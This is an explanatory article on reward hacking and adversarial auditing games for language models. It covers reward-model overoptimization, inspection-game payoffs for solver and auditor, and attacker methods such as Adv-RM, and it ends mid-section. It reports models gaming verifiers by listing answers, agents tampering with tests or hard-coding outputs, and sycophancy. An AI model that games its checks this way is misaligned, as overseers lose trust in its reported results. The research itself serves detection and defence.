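# Detecting reward model exploitation through adversarial auditing games

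## How training exploits a reward model, and what an auditing game adds

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a number, how much people would like the response. Developers train language models to raise that number because paying people to grade every training response would cost too much. But the estimate has errors, and a language model can drift during training towards bad responses that score well. An adversarial auditing game is a method for catching these responses, in which an attacker searches for them and an auditor learns to tell them from good ones.

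### From preferences to a training objective

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The procedure took its familiar form in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained a pretrained language model to imitate contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, which gives 36 pairs for a ranking of nine, and trained the reward model on these pairs. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made the high-scoring responses more probable. The labels were noisy,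 since contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The step from pairs to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference in strength:

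P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded human choices probable. For each pair, it minimises the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Suppose the network gives the preferred response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, so the implied probability of the human choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If the preferred response scores 3 points higher, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so widening the gap further can reduce the loss only slightly. Adding 10 to both scores has no effect because the loss depends only on their difference.

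A reward score therefore has no fixed meaning. It ranks a response against others of the kind the labellers compared, and the network may base that ranking on any feature that correlated with their choices.

Developers do not usually let the policy chase the score without limit. The standard objective is

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β is a weight that the developers choose. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). It is zero when the two models write alike and large when the policy often writes responses that the starting model would hardly ever have written. Suppose training makes a response eight times as probable. Its log ratio is log 8, about 2.1, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.21 points of reward. If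 the response scores a full point above the alternatives, the policy still gains by favouring it. The penalty is also the same whether a given amount of KL comes from a move towards good answers or bad ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) press this objection in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, arguing that a shift of tone towards flattery can add very little KL.

### Reward hacking

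Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward, the score the policy is trained to maximize, while true quality falls. A response with a high score and low quality is an exploit. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward does earn higher scores on new prompts, but those scores measure quality imperfectly.

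Length is the best-known case. Labellers find complex answers hard to check and tend to mistake length for thoroughness, so reward models learn to reward length and policies learn to pad their answers. Wang and colleagues also trace sycophancy, agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, to labellers' liking for having their own views confirmed.

Replacing the reward model does not remove the problem. Some developers prompt a language model to grade responses, but this judge has its own biases, which a policy can learn to exploit through phrasing or format. Others use automatic checks, such as unit tests for code or known answers in mathematics, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These checks are exact about what they cover, but they may cover little. A program can pass its unit tests by printing the expected outputs or by rewriting the tests.

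### How score and quality come apart

Human labels were too expensive for anyone to measure the effect closely, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did without the humans. They appointed one reward model of 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score along the way. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the results:

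- picking the proxy's favourite out of n sampled responses ("best-of-n"): gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight above). The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the whole gain in quality is gone, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, before testing it at n = 60,000, where it held. In their runs, the widely used KL penalty acted like stopping early on the same curve and didn't improve quality at a given distance, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

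They also worked out the effect of ordinary noise. If the proxy equalled true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, selecting for high scores would select partly for error. Quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score, and half as fast if quality and error had equal variance. For quality to fall as the score rises, there must be either errors that are not normally distributed or regions where high scores systematically coincide with low quality. An attacker looks for these regions.

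More labelling helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K reaches roughly log M, further optimisation doesn't improve true quality and may reduce it. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise that limit by only about 2.3 units of divergence. Both studies use a large reward model as the ground truth, so neither captures errors that the gold model shares with its proxies.

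Models can also exploit automatic checkers, with no learned reward model involved. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for the rule that separates them, for example that eastbound trains carry a red car. The checker tested only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, often skipped the rule and listed the eastbound trains by name. GPT-5-mini did so 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no RLVR training, never did. The two groups of models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence that RLVR caused the habit. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained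 two copies of one base model with the same pipeline but different checkers. The habit grew only under the checker that accepted lists. All of these results come from one kind of puzzle.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, addressed a weakness of such studies, the lack of an exact measure of true quality. In their task, a model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and a program can compute every minimal set of facts that settles the decision. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a flawed checker that tested only whether the cited facts were sufficient. On cases held out from training, the checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight facts when three were enough, since the checker did not penalize surplus facts. Training the same model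 on the exact measure raised its true score to 0.871. The size of the loss did not replicate well. The flawed checker did damage in all ten runs on a second implementation, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 in the original.

Working agents do this too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that current agents hard-code answers to the tests that check their work or tamper with the tests. The agents also reason openly about fooling the grader, sometimes while citing the instruction that forbids it.

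Score and quality diverge at different points in training, depending on the exploit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) plotted both for three exploits during RLHF on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The table also shows how common each exploit was before and after reinforcement learning with no special defence.

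| Exploit | Before | After | How score and quality part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers) | 34.1% | 67.6% | Together for a long stretch, then a late and inconspicuous split |
| Length (tokens per response) | 142 | 341 | Quality peaks early and declines while the score climbs |
| Code gaming (share of solutions) | 3.8% | 56.9% | Early and abrupt: the score jumps and quality collapses |

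A developer who checked quality a third of the way through training would probably catch the code gaming but miss the sycophancy. The code curve calls for some caution, because Beigi and colleagues describe true performance as falling below the starting model's, while their results table shows the share of problems solved on held-out tests rising from 31.6% to 37.1% under the same ordinary training. The curve and the table almost certainly don't describe the same measure at the same point in training.

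### Why the score cannot reveal an exploit

An exploit is by definition a response that the reward model scores highly, so checking the score again does not help detect it. Beigi and colleagues took 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with rewards above 0.85. The genuine ones averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. The averages are close partly because they picked responses with comparable scores, but they did find enough high-scoring responses of both kinds to fill the groups. In their plots of this high-scoring region, the mix also varied widely, with 32 genuine responses to 74 exploits for sycophancy and 2 to 303 for code gaming. Treating every very high score as suspect would have worked well on that code sample but penalized many genuine responses in the sycophancy one, and a developer facing a new task does not know which mix to expect.

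A pass/fail check gives a listed set of trains and a real rule exactly the same reward, 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours the hacked response over a correct one with the same reward. Relying on scores also caused problems for the evaluation organisation METR when it looked for cheating by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), staff first searched one set of tasks for abnormally high scores. They then read every run in the affected task families and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not earned unusual scores. On another set, many scores were pass or fail, with a maximum of 1, so searching for outliers could not work and METR had a second model read the outputs instead.

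### Attacker, auditor and the three objects of an audit

So an auditor needs information other than the score. It can read the response itself, run the answer on an altered version of the task, or inspect the reward model's activations, the internal values from which the network computes its score. It also needs examples of exploits to learn from. A list of known faults, such as padding, covers only what people have already noticed, so the attacker supplies new exploits. Beigi and colleagues, for instance, train the attacker and auditor against each other. Debate, a related proposal, rewards a critic for convincing a judge that a solution is wrong.

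The word "audit" covers work on three different objects, and a finding about one does not settle the others.

Auditors can check where a reward model's scores depart from true quality before any policy is trained on it. Arunkumar and colleagues did this with test explanations of known quality. They measured each checker's selection error, which is how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half an error. A checker that graded only the final decision had a selection error of 0.504, about the same as chance. The flawed checker described above had a selection error of 0.208, and it also tended to score too generously, which proved more harmful in training than scoring too harshly. However, a flaw found in an audit need not harm training. The researchers informally expected the policy to hack a language model judge because the judge's early scores were too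 generous. But the judge's selection error was only 0.090, and in a single run the policy finished at 0.865, level with training on the exact measure.

An audit of a single response checks whether that response deserves its high score. Helff and colleagues do this by renaming the trains that the response has to sort. A real rule about red cars still sorts them correctly, while a list of the old names fails. The test requires no access to the model's internals. Developers need verdicts on single responses to correct the reward during training.

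Investigators examining a finished policy may have neither the reward model nor any record of the training, but they want to know how the policy tends to behave, including on prompts that nobody has tried. A sample of answers with no visible flaws is weak evidence that the policy has none, because a flaw such as sycophancy may not show until a user disagrees with a correct answer. Researchers test how well investigators can find such flaws by running blind auditing games, in which one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and another team has to find it.

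### Measuring detection

An auditor that judges single responses usually gives each one a suspicion score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a response counts as an exploit. A good response above the threshold is a false positive, and an exploit below it is a false negative. If three good responses score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two exploits score 0.4 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags one of the three good responses and misses one of the two exploits. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both exploits but still flags the same good response. Raising it to 0.7 clears all the good responses but still misses one exploit.

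The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good response. It measures the auditor's ranking without fixing a threshold. In the example, the auditor orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The selection error is computed similarly, but it counts the pairs in which the reward model prefers the wrong response.

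How far a developer can trust a flag depends on how common exploits are, so it can't be judged from the AUC or the error rates alone. Suppose an auditor wrongly flags 5% of good responses and misses 5% of exploits. Among 10,000 responses with 100 exploits, it flags 95 exploits and 495 good responses, so about one flag in six is right. If 4,000 of the responses are exploits, more than nine flags in ten are right. METR reported very high false-positive rates for both of its search methods and relied on people to read the flagged runs. That is workable for an evaluation, but much less so for a training run that must score every response automatically.

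The figures also depend on which exploits were in the test. An AUC measures how well an auditor detects exploits drawn at random from some collection. When a policy trains against the auditor, the exploits the auditor misses keep their reward and become more common, so the policy's exploits are not a random sample.

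## Deciding what each player is rewarded for

A learning auditor needs its own reward. If it gains reward for each exploit it catches and loses reward for false alarms, then as the policy behaves better and fewer exploits remain, the auditor does best by not looking for them. Game theorists call this kind of conflict an inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the applications.

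### Payoffs and equilibrium

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use an inspection game to choose rewards for two language models. One, the solver, is the policy: it answers prompts. The other, the auditor, decides whether an answer should go to a thorough check. The solver behaves well with probability p, and the auditor audits with probability a. In the simplest version a check always reveals the truth, and the auditor has to choose without knowing whether this particular answer is good. Six quantities fix the payoffs:

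- r_A, the solver's reward when a check finds the answer good or no check takes place
- r_M, the solver's lower reward, usually a penalty, when a check finds misbehaviour
- Ω, the solver's extra gain from misbehaving, with or without a check
- r_catch, the auditor's reward for catching misbehaviour
- r_fp, the auditor's cost for auditing a good answer (a false positive)
- r_audit, the auditor's cost for any audit

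When the policy exploits a reward model, Ω corresponds to the extra score an exploit earns over an honest answer. Agarwal and colleagues use "gain" only as shorthand for the fact that training makes a behaviour more probable when it earns more reward, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

Misbehaving earns the solver Ω and costs it r_A − r_M whenever an audit follows, so the advantage of behaving well is

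a(r_A − r_M) − Ω

An audit earns r_catch if the solver misbehaved, costs r_fp if it didn't, and costs r_audit either way. The auditor's average gain from an audit is therefore

(1 − p)r_catch − p·r_fp − r_audit

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If both players randomize, each must be indifferent between its two actions, since otherwise it would always take the better one. Setting both expressions to zero gives

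p* = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)  and  a* = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

In this example, r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2, r_fp = 1, Ω = 0.3 and the penalty gap r_A − r_M is 2. With these values, the solver behaves well 40% of the time and the auditor checks 15% of answers. The table shows the effect of changing one payoff at a time.

| Change | Good behaviour | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 15% |
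| Penalty gap raised from 2 to 4 | 40% | 7.5% |
| Gain from misbehaving raised from 0.3 to 0.6 | 40% | 30% |
| Catch reward raised from 1 to 4 | 76% | 15% |
| False-positive cost cut from 1 to 0 | 80% | 15% |

Doubling the penalty gap doesn't change how often the solver behaves well, because p* doesn't depend on the solver's payoffs. The harsher penalty would deter the solver at the old audit rate, but with less misbehaviour to catch, auditing would no longer be worthwhile. The audit rate would then fall until misbehaving was again worth the risk. Raising the catch reward does improve behaviour. It makes auditing worthwhile even when misbehaviour is fairly rare, so the solver has to behave well more often before the auditor becomes indifferent. The returns diminish, and 95% good behaviour would take a catch reward of 23. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, describes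 the general pattern that when both sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. People don't follow this theory exactly. According to the laboratory studies that Agarwal and colleagues review, higher punishment does reduce inspection, but offenders also respond to it more than the equilibrium predicts.

This example has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each player always does the same thing. If the solver always misbehaves and nobody audits, the auditor would gain 0.8 per answer by auditing, so it starts. Once it audits everything, the solver gains 0.3 from misbehaving but loses 2, so it stops misbehaving. The auditor then loses 1.2 each time it audits a good answer, so it stops auditing, and the solver misbehaves again to gain 0.3. The same cycle occurs whenever Ω is positive but smaller than the penalty gap, a catch adds more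 to the auditor's reward than an audit subtracts, and auditing a good answer reduces that reward. Outside those conditions, the players can reach a pure equilibrium. For example, if Ω exceeds the penalty gap, the solver misbehaves even under constant auditing.

Mistakes can also create a pure equilibrium. A solver that tries to behave well will sometimes fail, and a fallible check will sometimes wrongly flag a good answer, so the auditor can always earn rewards for catches. Agarwal and colleagues show that the auditor will then audit everything if the reward for a catch is large enough, and the solver will keep trying to behave if the penalty gap is large enough. But a developer with expensive checks wants to avoid constant auditing.

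Neither player's payoff includes the harm from an uncaught exploit. *Optimal contracts for agents who play inspection games*, a research project summary from Forschung Sachsen-Anhalt, notes this gap in the standard game and adds a principal who suffers the harm. Agarwal and colleagues likewise give the developer separate values: 1 for a correct answer left alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught error. On this scale, the equilibrium in the example is worth −0.14 per answer. The best outcome for the developer is good behaviour without audits, but the solver then gains by misbehaving.

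### Why training may not settle

Training may not settle at a mixed equilibrium, even a well-chosen one. Suppose the audit rate in the example drifts up to 20%. Good behaviour now earns more reward than misbehaviour, so training raises the rate of good behaviour past 40%. Auditing then lowers the auditor's reward, so the audit rate drops below 15% and misbehaviour earns more again. The players can keep cycling because, at the equilibrium, each earns the same expected reward from either action and has no incentive to stay there.

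*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for follow-the-regularized-leader, a large family of learning rules. Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned and smoothly shifts probability towards the actions with the highest totals. Under these rules, an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby play only if every player has a single best reply, which rules out every mixed equilibrium. The proof tracks a set of possible starting points in the space of running totals. Learning moves and stretches this set but preserves its volume, so it cannot shrink onto a mixed equilibrium.

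Training rewards are also noisy because they come from random samples. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, found that noise drives every player arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. Each player then keeps returning close to a pure strategy, though not always the same one. Play can't converge unless the game has a pure equilibrium. For an auditor, this would mean long spells of checking almost everything or almost nothing.

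These theorems concern players with a short list of actions, whereas a language model's parameters affect its behaviour on all prompts at once. The same problems may therefore arise when training language models, but the theorems don't establish that they will. Average play over a whole run can be more stable than play at any moment, but a developer deploys the model from one point in training.

### Changing the rewards during training

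Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as the players learn. Fixed rewards can place the mixed equilibrium close to a state of good behaviour and light auditing, but training may not stay near that equilibrium. Because models change gradually, a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might keep them near it.

They tested the idea on programming problems. The solver and the auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the problem and the program, then either abstained or wrote a single test that a correct program would pass and this one would fail. Separate ground-truth tests determined whether the program was correct. In each of 80 rounds, the solver trained against a frozen auditor and then the auditor trained against the frozen solver, for 75 steps each.

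Before each round, the controller picked one of eight reward profiles. Some gave a larger reward for abstaining, for example, and others punished missed bugs more heavily. The controller kept a running average of the developer's value under each profile, giving recent rounds more weight. It then drew a random number around each average, with a wider spread for profiles it had tried less, and picked the profile with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours profiles that have worked well but keeps trying the others.

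The three baselines were a solver trained alone for the same total number of steps, a pair with simple 0-or-1 rewards ("fixed binary"), and a pair that kept the controller's default profile throughout ("fixed default"). Agarwal and colleagues call an incorrect program a hallucination, and their hallucination rate is the share of such programs among all samples, including abstentions. The rate began at 0.619 on 200 held-out tasks with eight samples each. The table lists the final rates beside the solver's rewards. A correct program earned a reward of 1 in every run.

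| Run | Abstaining | Wrong, uncaught | Wrong, caught | Final hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | no auditor | 0.622 |
| Fixed binary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.608 |
| Fixed default | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.598 |
| Adaptive (mean of the eight profiles) | 0.17 | 0.01 | −1.03 | 0.286 |

The adaptive run more than halved the rate, ending 52% below the best baseline. Most of the improvement came from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues blocked the final solver from abstaining, 58% of its programs failed, only slightly below the initial 62%. These figures imply that it normally abstained on about a third of the held-out samples. It chose those samples fairly well, since it failed on 86% of them when forced to answer.

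This behavior carried over to LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems. On 400 tasks, the hallucination rate was 0.5675, against 0.84 for the fixed-binary pair and 0.8525 for the original model. The programs it submitted were also right more often than any other system's. But it solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-binary solver. It also abstained so much that its score on the developer's own scale was below those of the original model, the fixed-binary pair and the solver trained alone. When it could not abstain, it failed on 85% of these tasks, about the same as the original model. The training therefore seems to have taught it when to decline these problems without improving its ability to solve them.

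A solver can easily get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of held-out samples and solved 1.5%. The adaptive pair did not collapse into abstaining on nearly everything.

The fixed-default run failed as the inspection game suggests, because the auditor stopped auditing. By round 46 it abstained 99.7% of the time. With the auditor abstaining, the solver earned 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for a wrong one, the same as for abstaining, so guessing could not earn it less than abstaining. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the auditor's abstentions to correct programs becoming common, which fits poorly with the held-out results, where about 60% of samples were still wrong programs. A simpler explanation may be that the default profile deducted 2 points from the auditor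 for an invalid test and none for abstaining on a faulty program.

It is less clear that adapting the rewards caused the gain. The controller ended with nearly equal estimates for all eight profiles, from 0.260 to 0.278, and had used each between 8 and 11 times. Picking profiles at random would have produced much the same schedule, but Agarwal and colleagues did not run that comparison. They also did not try a fixed reward equal to the average of the profiles, which would reward abstaining more than an uncaught error. A solver trained on that reward might have learned the same selective abstention, or it might have collapsed like the solver trained alone. Each variant had only one training run, so the confidence intervals reflect the sampling of tasks but not the variation between runs. The solver's reward also relied on ground-truth tests, which a developer who needs a reward model usually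 lacks.

### Committing to an audit rate

A developer can also avoid the circle by fixing the audit rate in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a standard survey, treats this as inspector leadership, in which the inspector commits to an announced strategy and the other side responds.

In the running example, suppose the training code sends a random 16% of answers to a check, however few exploits turn up. The solver still gains 0.3 by misbehaving but now loses 0.32 on average, so it does best by always behaving well. On the developer's scale, each answer is worth about 0.79, compared with −0.14 at the mixed equilibrium. The audit rate is almost the same in both cases, but here the audits continue after misbehaviour has disappeared.

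Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, show how sharp the threshold can be. In their example, people can claim a benefit of 1 or 2, half of them qualify only for the lower one, and a false claim for the higher one carries a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes it. Everyone claims the higher benefit until the audit rate passes 25%. Everyone then tells the truth, and the principal's payoff jumps from about 0.25 to almost 1.9. People are indifferent at exactly 25%, so a cautious principal audits slightly more than that. Das and colleagues also prove that under commitment a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the principal. If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve the audit rate without changing anyone's behaviour, and so spend less on audits.

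The developer, who bears the harm, should set the audit rate in advance, rather than the auditor. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who commits to a rate first can secure lawful behaviour with the same inspection rate as in the mixed equilibrium, provided the inspector is better off at that rate when the other side obeys. An auditor paid per catch does not meet this condition. At a 15% rate, the auditor in the example earns 0.12 per answer if the solver always misbehaves and loses 0.18 if it always behaves. If the auditor could choose, it would commit to a rate just under the threshold, and the solver would misbehave every time. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) likewise found that when the inspector commits first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. The advice from the mixed equilibrium to raise the catch reward can therefore backfire when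 the auditor sets its own rate in advance.

A committed audit rate need not be secret. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) model a defender that chooses how to spread its audits and how hard to punish, where harsher punishment also reduces the defender's utility. They argue that an audit scheme, like a cipher, should work even when the adversary knows the method. The adversary must still be unable to predict which answers will be checked, and it must believe the rate. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), hidden audits deter people only as much as they expect to be audited, and they may expect fewer audits than actually take place. A policy in training is not told the rate and learns it from the penalties it receives, so it may learn slowly from very rare audits even if the penalties are large enough in theory.

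Random checks can also be combined with an auditor that reads the answers. In a scheme that Agarwal and colleagues propose but have not tested, every answer the auditor flags goes to a stronger judge, along with a random share ρ of the rest. The judge might be a person or a debate between models. If random review exposes an error that the auditor passed over, both models can lose reward, so staying silent is no longer safe for the auditor. Leaving aside the solver's honest mistakes, misbehaviour stops paying when

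(r_A − r_M)(q_M·κ_tp − q_A·κ_fp) > Ω

q_M and q_A are the shares of bad and good answers that reach the judge, and κ_tp and κ_fp are the shares of those bad and good answers that the judge condemns. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of the bad answers it sees and 10% of the good ones. If the auditor never flags anything, q_M and q_A equal ρ, and deterring the solver in the running example requires random review of more than 21% of answers, compared with 15% for a perfect judge. If the auditor flags half the bad answers and none of the good ones, flagging alone deters the solver. An auditor that flags good answers more often than bad ones can undo the deterrence.

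Random review also lets the developer estimate how many errors the auditor misses. Each reviewed answer that the auditor did not flag counts as 1/ρ answers, or twenty at a review rate of ρ = 0.05. A low review rate saves money but makes the estimate noisy. The developer can also use the judge's verdict to correct the reward. Some prover-verifier games use the same order of moves, with the verifier committing first.

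These thresholds depend on Ω, which a developer seldom knows in advance. It differs between prompts and changes during training as the policy finds exploits that earn more reward. In the example, an exploit worth 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises the required audit rate from 15% to 25%, and one worth more than 2 gives the policy a net gain even if the developer checks every answer. To set the audit rate and the penalty, the developer needs a rough estimate of how much reward the policy can gain from the reward model's worst errors.

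## Searching a reward model for exploits

A developer can look for a reward model's worst errors before training any policy on it. Search methods differ mainly in how much the developer must know beforehand. Some check a list of suspected weaknesses, others generate and test hypotheses, and the most open-ended methods train a language model to attack the reward model.

### Checking a list of known weaknesses

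The simplest search alters test examples in ways that should not change which response is better, then compares the reward model's scores before and after. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses ten alterations. Five change the prompt by adding emphasis such as quotation marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a meaningless username, a meaningless web link, or typing errors. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, adding length, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or combining translation with added length and formatting.

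The search tracks the reward model's confidence in the human choice, which is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from its scores for the two responses. If the preferred response leads by 2 points before an alteration and by 1 point after it, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A plain accuracy test would miss this fall because the preferred response still scores higher.

To rule out chance, Zang and colleagues record the change in confidence for every pair, then repeatedly shuffle the data by flipping the sign of each change at random. If an alteration had no systematic effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and the real data would resemble the shuffled data. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and c is the number that show a fall at least as strong as the real one. For example, if 4 of 999 shuffles show such a fall, p is 0.005. Even a trivial fall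 is significant in a large enough sample, so a reward model fails only if the average fall, divided by its standard deviation, also exceeds a margin that the developer chooses. Running ten tests makes a false alarm more likely, so a further correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses.

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models and counted 21 failures on chat examples. The count depends on the definition of failure: in their table, 22 models show a significant fall on at least one alteration, but only 15 do on alterations of both prompts and responses. Translation and synonyms did the most damage. To check whether the audit predicts harm, they took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained two policies with each, one on clean data and one on altered data. The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the policy from altered data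 beat the one from clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is good evidence about the ten alterations, which were used in both the audit and the training, but it provides little evidence about other exploits. Picking models from the two extremes also tends to strengthen a correlation.

Benchmarks of known exploits have similar strengths and limits. *HARVE* (2026) paired good responses with hacked ones and found that eight open reward models preferred the good one in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. These averages hid severe weaknesses. One model preferred the good response only 21% of the time when the hack removed expressions of uncertainty.

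Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but passing them shows only that a model withstands the alterations on the list. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was one of four models with no significant drop on any of the ten alterations. Yet a trained attacker, described below, fooled it in every case that human annotators checked, and it gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt.

### Generating explanations and testing them

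He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use a language model instead of a list to find candidate features. They train this model, the explainer, to read two responses to the same prompt and propose features that might explain the higher score, such as a closing summary. They then rewrite the low-scoring response to add the proposed feature and the high-scoring one to remove it, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

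The explainer first learns to imitate explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. It then trains on its own proposals, learning to prefer those that passed to those that failed. With one reward model and a 4-billion-parameter explainer, this second stage raised the share of explanations that passed both checks from 32% to 48%. Across three reward models and three explainers, the final share ranged from 38% to 48%. More than half of the explanations still fail, so a developer should test each one before acting on it.

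A feature that passes is not necessarily an exploit, since a reward model may rightly favour correct arithmetic. Someone has to pick out the features that are unrelated to quality. He et al. insert these features into rejected responses and retrain the reward model to keep preferring the better answer, which they report makes it harder to hack. But the explainer can only describe differences between existing responses. If no response in the data repeats the prompt, the explanations are unlikely to mention repetition.

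In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use a reward model's scores to steer a language model towards generating responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. Their method requires no prior knowledge of which features matter.

### Training a policy to attack

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, go further and train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Their method, Adv-RM, has to tell exploits from good responses, since both score highly. It uses a second reward model as a rough substitute for true quality, and the attacker looks for responses that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low. The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and earns

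- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T
- R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The weight λ is usually above 1, and Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12. C is meant to make any response below the threshold worse than any response above it. Bukharin and colleagues list C as −25, but the formula works as they describe only if C subtracts 25 points.

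The table shows some invented cases with λ = 10, T = 0 and a deduction of 25 points.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and both models score it highly | 1.5 | 1.2 | −10.5 |
| Good, but the target scores it much higher | 4 | 1 | −6 |
| Bad, and only the target scores it highly | 1 | −2 | 21 |
| Bad, and both models score it low | −1 | −2 | −26 |
| Bad, but both models score it highly | 3 | 2 | −17 |

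The two models' scores differ by 3 points on both the exploit that works only on the target and the good response that the target scores much higher. An attacker rewarded only for this difference would get the same reward for either response, but with λ = 10 the exploit earns 27 points more.

Some of the responses produced in training are not exploits, so Bukharin and colleagues keep a response only if R₁ exceeds T and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. If the values for ordinary responses followed a normal distribution, about one in 40 would meet the second condition by chance.

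An attack succeeds if it produces a pair of responses that the target and the ground truth rank in opposite orders. Two similar responses can meet this condition by chance, so experiments with a known gold reward model also use a strict test. The target must score the attack above the average ordinary response, while its gold score must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

Bukharin and colleagues first attacked a small reward model trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On the test prompts, every Adv-RM attack passed the strict test. Responses from a policy trained against the target for three times as long as was useful passed only 1.3% of the time, because they were often good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Attacks that swapped words for synonyms, changed the style or borrowed responses from other prompts never passed. On the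 training prompts, Adv-RM's strict success rate fell from 93% to 73% without the filter, to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

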